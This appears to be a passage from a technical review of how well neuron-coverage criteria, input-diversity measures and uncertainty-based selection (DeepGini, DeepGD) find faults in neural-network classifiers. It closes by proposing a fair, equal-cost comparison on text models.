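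The most successful measure, geometric diversity, is det(V Vᵀ), where each row of V holds the VGG-16 features of one image. It does not use the tested model. Suppose images 1, 2 and 3 have the feature vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). For images 1 and 2, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. For images 1 and 3 it is 1, because their feature vectors are orthogonal, and for two identical images it would be 0.

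They also tried compression distance, which had improved the ordering of prompts in Yoon and colleagues' experiments on text. On images, it did not rise as they added classes to a suite, and computing it for one suite of 100 images took about an hour, so they dropped it.

Each measure had 30 results, from six pairs of model and dataset at five suite sizes:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with the number of clusters |
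|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 of 30 |
| KMNC | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 of 30 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC | 2 of 30 each |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 of 30 |

Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the most active in their layer for at least one input. Across all the coverage criteria, 18 of the 210 results were significant and positive, while chance alone would produce about five.

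These counts exaggerate the gap. With 60 suites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the correlations for geometric diversity are often only just above that. On the two digit models, the clothing model and the 12-layer network, they range from 0.25 to 0.39 and average 0.31. Top-k coverage averages 0.17 on the same models, and its correlations are positive in all 20 results, though mostly too weak to be significant. On the clothing model, KMNC averages 0.25, compared with 0.29 for geometric diversity. Image diversity is still the better guide overall, but a correlation of 0.31 explains only about a tenth of the variation in the suites' ranking.

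The comparison also favours geometric diversity, because that metric uses the same VGG-16 features that define the failure clusters. Images that are spread out in those features will tend to have failures that are spread out too. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem in two of the models by clustering the whole test set, including the correctly classified images. Suites that included images from more of these clusters did not include images from more failure clusters. This is somewhat reassuring, but using a second set of features would have been a more direct check.

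A bigger difficulty is that, in small suites, counting clusters is almost the same as counting failures. The 12-layer network gets about 17 of every 100 images wrong. If those 17 failures fell at random into 187 equally common clusters, they would reach about 16 of them. The two counts differ much only in larger suites, where 1,000 images would give about 171 failures in about 112 clusters. Real clusters differ in size, so the true numbers of clusters will be lower. To isolate the variety of the failures, the suites should have contained equal numbers of failures as well as equal numbers of images.

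Coverage and geometric diversity were also largely unrelated, with significant positive correlations in 13 of 175 cases. Ren and colleagues had found that coverage does reflect the variety of test inputs for transformers, but they compared suites of different texts with suites full of near-copies. Random samples of a test set differ much less in variety, and these coverage criteria seem to reflect little of that smaller difference.

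### Adding diversity to uncertainty

An uncertainty score is computed for each input separately, so selecting inputs by score may fill a suite with failures of one kind. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes a selection tool that searches for a set of inputs with both a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity.

Suppose the three example images have DeepGini scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, and a tester can afford to label two of them:

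| Selection | Average DeepGini | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Images 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Images 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

DeepGini alone would choose images 1 and 2. The third selection is no better than the second on either measure, so DeepGD discards it. Each of the first two is better than the other on one measure, so DeepGD keeps both as candidates. A real test set has far too many combinations to list, so DeepGD starts with random selections of the required size and improves them with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm designed for such trade-offs.

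The evaluation used the same image datasets and the same way of estimating faults. DeepGD consistently found the most faults, with a lead of up to 4 percentage points over the second-best method. Excluding random selection, which did much worse, its lead over the weakest method that needs no access to the model's internals was up to 14 points. DeepGini was one of the nine existing methods in the comparison, so adding diversity to it gained at most 14 points. Selection by coverage did poorly.

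The ranking of the other methods changed with the dataset, model and selection size, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend DeepGD mainly because it was never a bad choice. Its small lead over the runner-up may be partly due to the evaluation, which counts clusters in the same VGG-16 features whose diversity DeepGD maximises.

Variety seems to help find more faults, but here it comes from the inputs rather than from coverage. This is unfavourable for coverage, because a criterion would have to find faults that a varied selection of uncertain inputs misses.

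### A more favourable study of coverage

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) reach the most positive conclusions about coverage in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, a revised version of the study in which Chen and colleagues compared suites of equal size. The revision adds TextCNN, a text model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic with 77.68% accuracy. TextCNN is a convolutional network, a type more common for images, and is very small by 2026 standards.

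For each model and attack, they built 500 suites of 800 inputs in which between 0% and 70% of the inputs fail. They then correlated coverage with the share of failing inputs. These are the results for the two models that do not use images:

| Criterion | DeepSpeech, spoken words | TextCNN, newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| NC | −0.68 | −0.15 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | −0.91 | −0.12 |
| KMNC | −0.79 | 0.80 |
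| NBC | 0.27 | −0.20 |
| SNAC | 0.34 | −0.23 |

KMNC's correlation of 0.80 on text is one of the strongest results for any neuron-level criterion on a language task. On speech its correlation is −0.79, so a tester could not know in advance whether the correlation would be positive or negative. The failing posts also come mostly from an attack that replaces words. Without label-preserving noise for comparison, the results don't show whether KMNC responds to the failures or to the unusual words.

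Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better still, with 0.96 on text and at least 0.83 on speech. The earlier version of the study casts doubt on whether this reflects failures. When Chen and colleagues mixed adversarial recordings into DeepSpeech's suites, surprise coverage correlated at 0.81 with the share of failures. With natural recordings only, the correlation fell to 0.07, and no criterion exceeded 0.20. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because suites of 1,000 natural recordings all contain 55 failures, give or take about seven, which leaves little variation to detect, but surprise coverage may also be detecting the attack itself.

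The results for surprise coverage also depend heavily on its upper limit. On digits, when Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08.

Yan and colleagues also measured diversity, by which they mean the number of classes in a suite. On six image classifiers they kept both the suite size and the share of failures fixed and added classes. NC rose with the number of classes in every case, with correlations from 0.65 to 1.00, and top-k coverage did about as well. Surprise coverage did not rise. (They correlated the median coverage at ten levels of diversity, which hides the variation between individual suites and makes the correlations look stronger.)

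Coverage behaved differently again when a suite contained only a tenth of the classes, which for LeNet-5 on digits means images of a single digit. The correlation between NC and the share of failures, which had been between −0.05 and 0.22, rose to between 0.72 and 0.85. The correlation for KMNC rose from −0.85 or lower to 0.53 or higher. Yan and colleagues explain that a misclassified image tends to activate the neurons of the class it is mistaken for. A 3 misclassified as an 8 therefore adds coverage to a suite of threes, but not to a suite that already has plenty of eights.

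They conclude that the two kinds of criteria complement each other. They advise first using neuron coverage to guide test generation from one class at a time, then using surprise coverage on seeds from all classes. As a trial, they ran a search guided by neuron coverage on LeNet-5 and found more failures when the 200 seeds came from fewer classes. They do not report an unguided search from the same seeds, which may also have found more failures with fewer classes.

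This finding is about classes, though, and a class can contain many faults or share a fault with other classes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not determine whether two failures come from the same bug. The predicted labels would also reveal the 3 mistaken for an 8. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion, finding that some of the criteria are useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, but that they are not robust enough.

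### Clustering failures in text

VGG-16 accepts only images, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues leave text and audio to later work. The coverage experiments on testRNN, MNCOVER, LeCov and Ren and colleagues' transformers count failing texts or failing seeds without grouping them by cause. To group them, a researcher would first have to choose an embedding that turns each text into a vector, and this choice can determine the result.

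Take four positive or negative film reviews that a model gets wrong:

| | Western | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "This western is not worth your evening" | "This comedy is not worth your evening" |
| Sarcasm | "A fine western, if you enjoy looking at sand" | "A fine comedy, if you enjoy silence" |

An ordinary sentence embedding represents what a text is about, so it may well put the two westerns in one cluster and the two comedies in another. Suppose one suite finds both westerns and another finds both negations. The first has found two faults and the second only one. Counting subject clusters would rank the suites the other way round, because the first suite's failures fall in one cluster and the second's in two.

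Labels are less useful for telling failures apart here than they are with images. An image classifier with ten labels can confuse them in 90 ways, counting each direction separately, while a sentiment classifier with two labels can make only two kinds of mistake.

Embedding failures with the tested model's own internal states might place those with a common cause closer together. However, it would favour coverage, just as VGG-16 features favour geometric diversity, because a suite chosen to spread over those states would be scored on how widely its failures spread over them. An independent embedding avoids this bias. For mutated texts, a researcher could also embed the change from the seed instead of the whole text, to remove most of the subject matter from the embedding.

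A researcher can recognise a topic cluster by counting the correctly classified texts in it as well as the failures, then comparing its error rate with the model's overall rate. Suppose the model misclassifies 8% of all reviews. If it also misclassifies about 8% of the reviews in the "western" cluster, the cluster is just a topic. If it misclassifies 60% of the reviews in a cluster of double negatives, there is probably a fault. The researcher can then write new double negatives about other subjects, as a CheckList user would, and see whether the model fails on those as well.

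### A comparison at equal cost

An experiment on text could start with 20,000 ordinary, unlabelled reviews and a few trained copies of the same model. Five methods would each select reviews from this pool: random selection, a coverage criterion, DeepGini, text diversity alone, and DeepGini combined with text diversity. Using ordinary reviews instead of mutated ones avoids doubts about labels.

A comparison at equal cost should count both human labour and computing. If calculating coverage costs £30 more than calculating DeepGini, and labels cost 60p each as in the AEON study, the DeepGini suite should receive another 50 labelled reviews. Comparing suites of equal size would ignore the extra cost of calculating coverage.

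The researcher would then pool the failures from all five methods and cluster them once, without knowing which method found which. Clustering each suite separately could split one suite's failures more finely than another's. People should read a sample from each cluster and name the likely cause, and the researcher should repeat the whole analysis with a second embedding. If the ranking of the methods changes, the clusters are too unreliable to settle the question.

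For each method, the researcher would report the number of failures, the number of clusters, and the clusters that no other method found. A method with more failures will usually reach more clusters, so the researcher should also count the clusters in equal-sized random samples of failures from each suite. Failures where the model was confident should be counted separately, because uncertainty scores rank them last. The same counts would show whether a filter such as MNCOVER removes only repeated failures or whole clusters.

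Measuring the overlap between methods requires a control, since even two random suites find different faults. Suppose a model has 100 equally common faults and two random suites contain 50 failures each. Each suite will find about 40 faults, and they will share about 16, so each finds about 24 that the other misses. If a coverage suite finds 24 faults that DeepGini missed, a second batch of DeepGini's choices might therefore have found them all too. A fair test compares the new faults that coverage adds to a DeepGini suite with those that the next most uncertain reviews would add for the same money.
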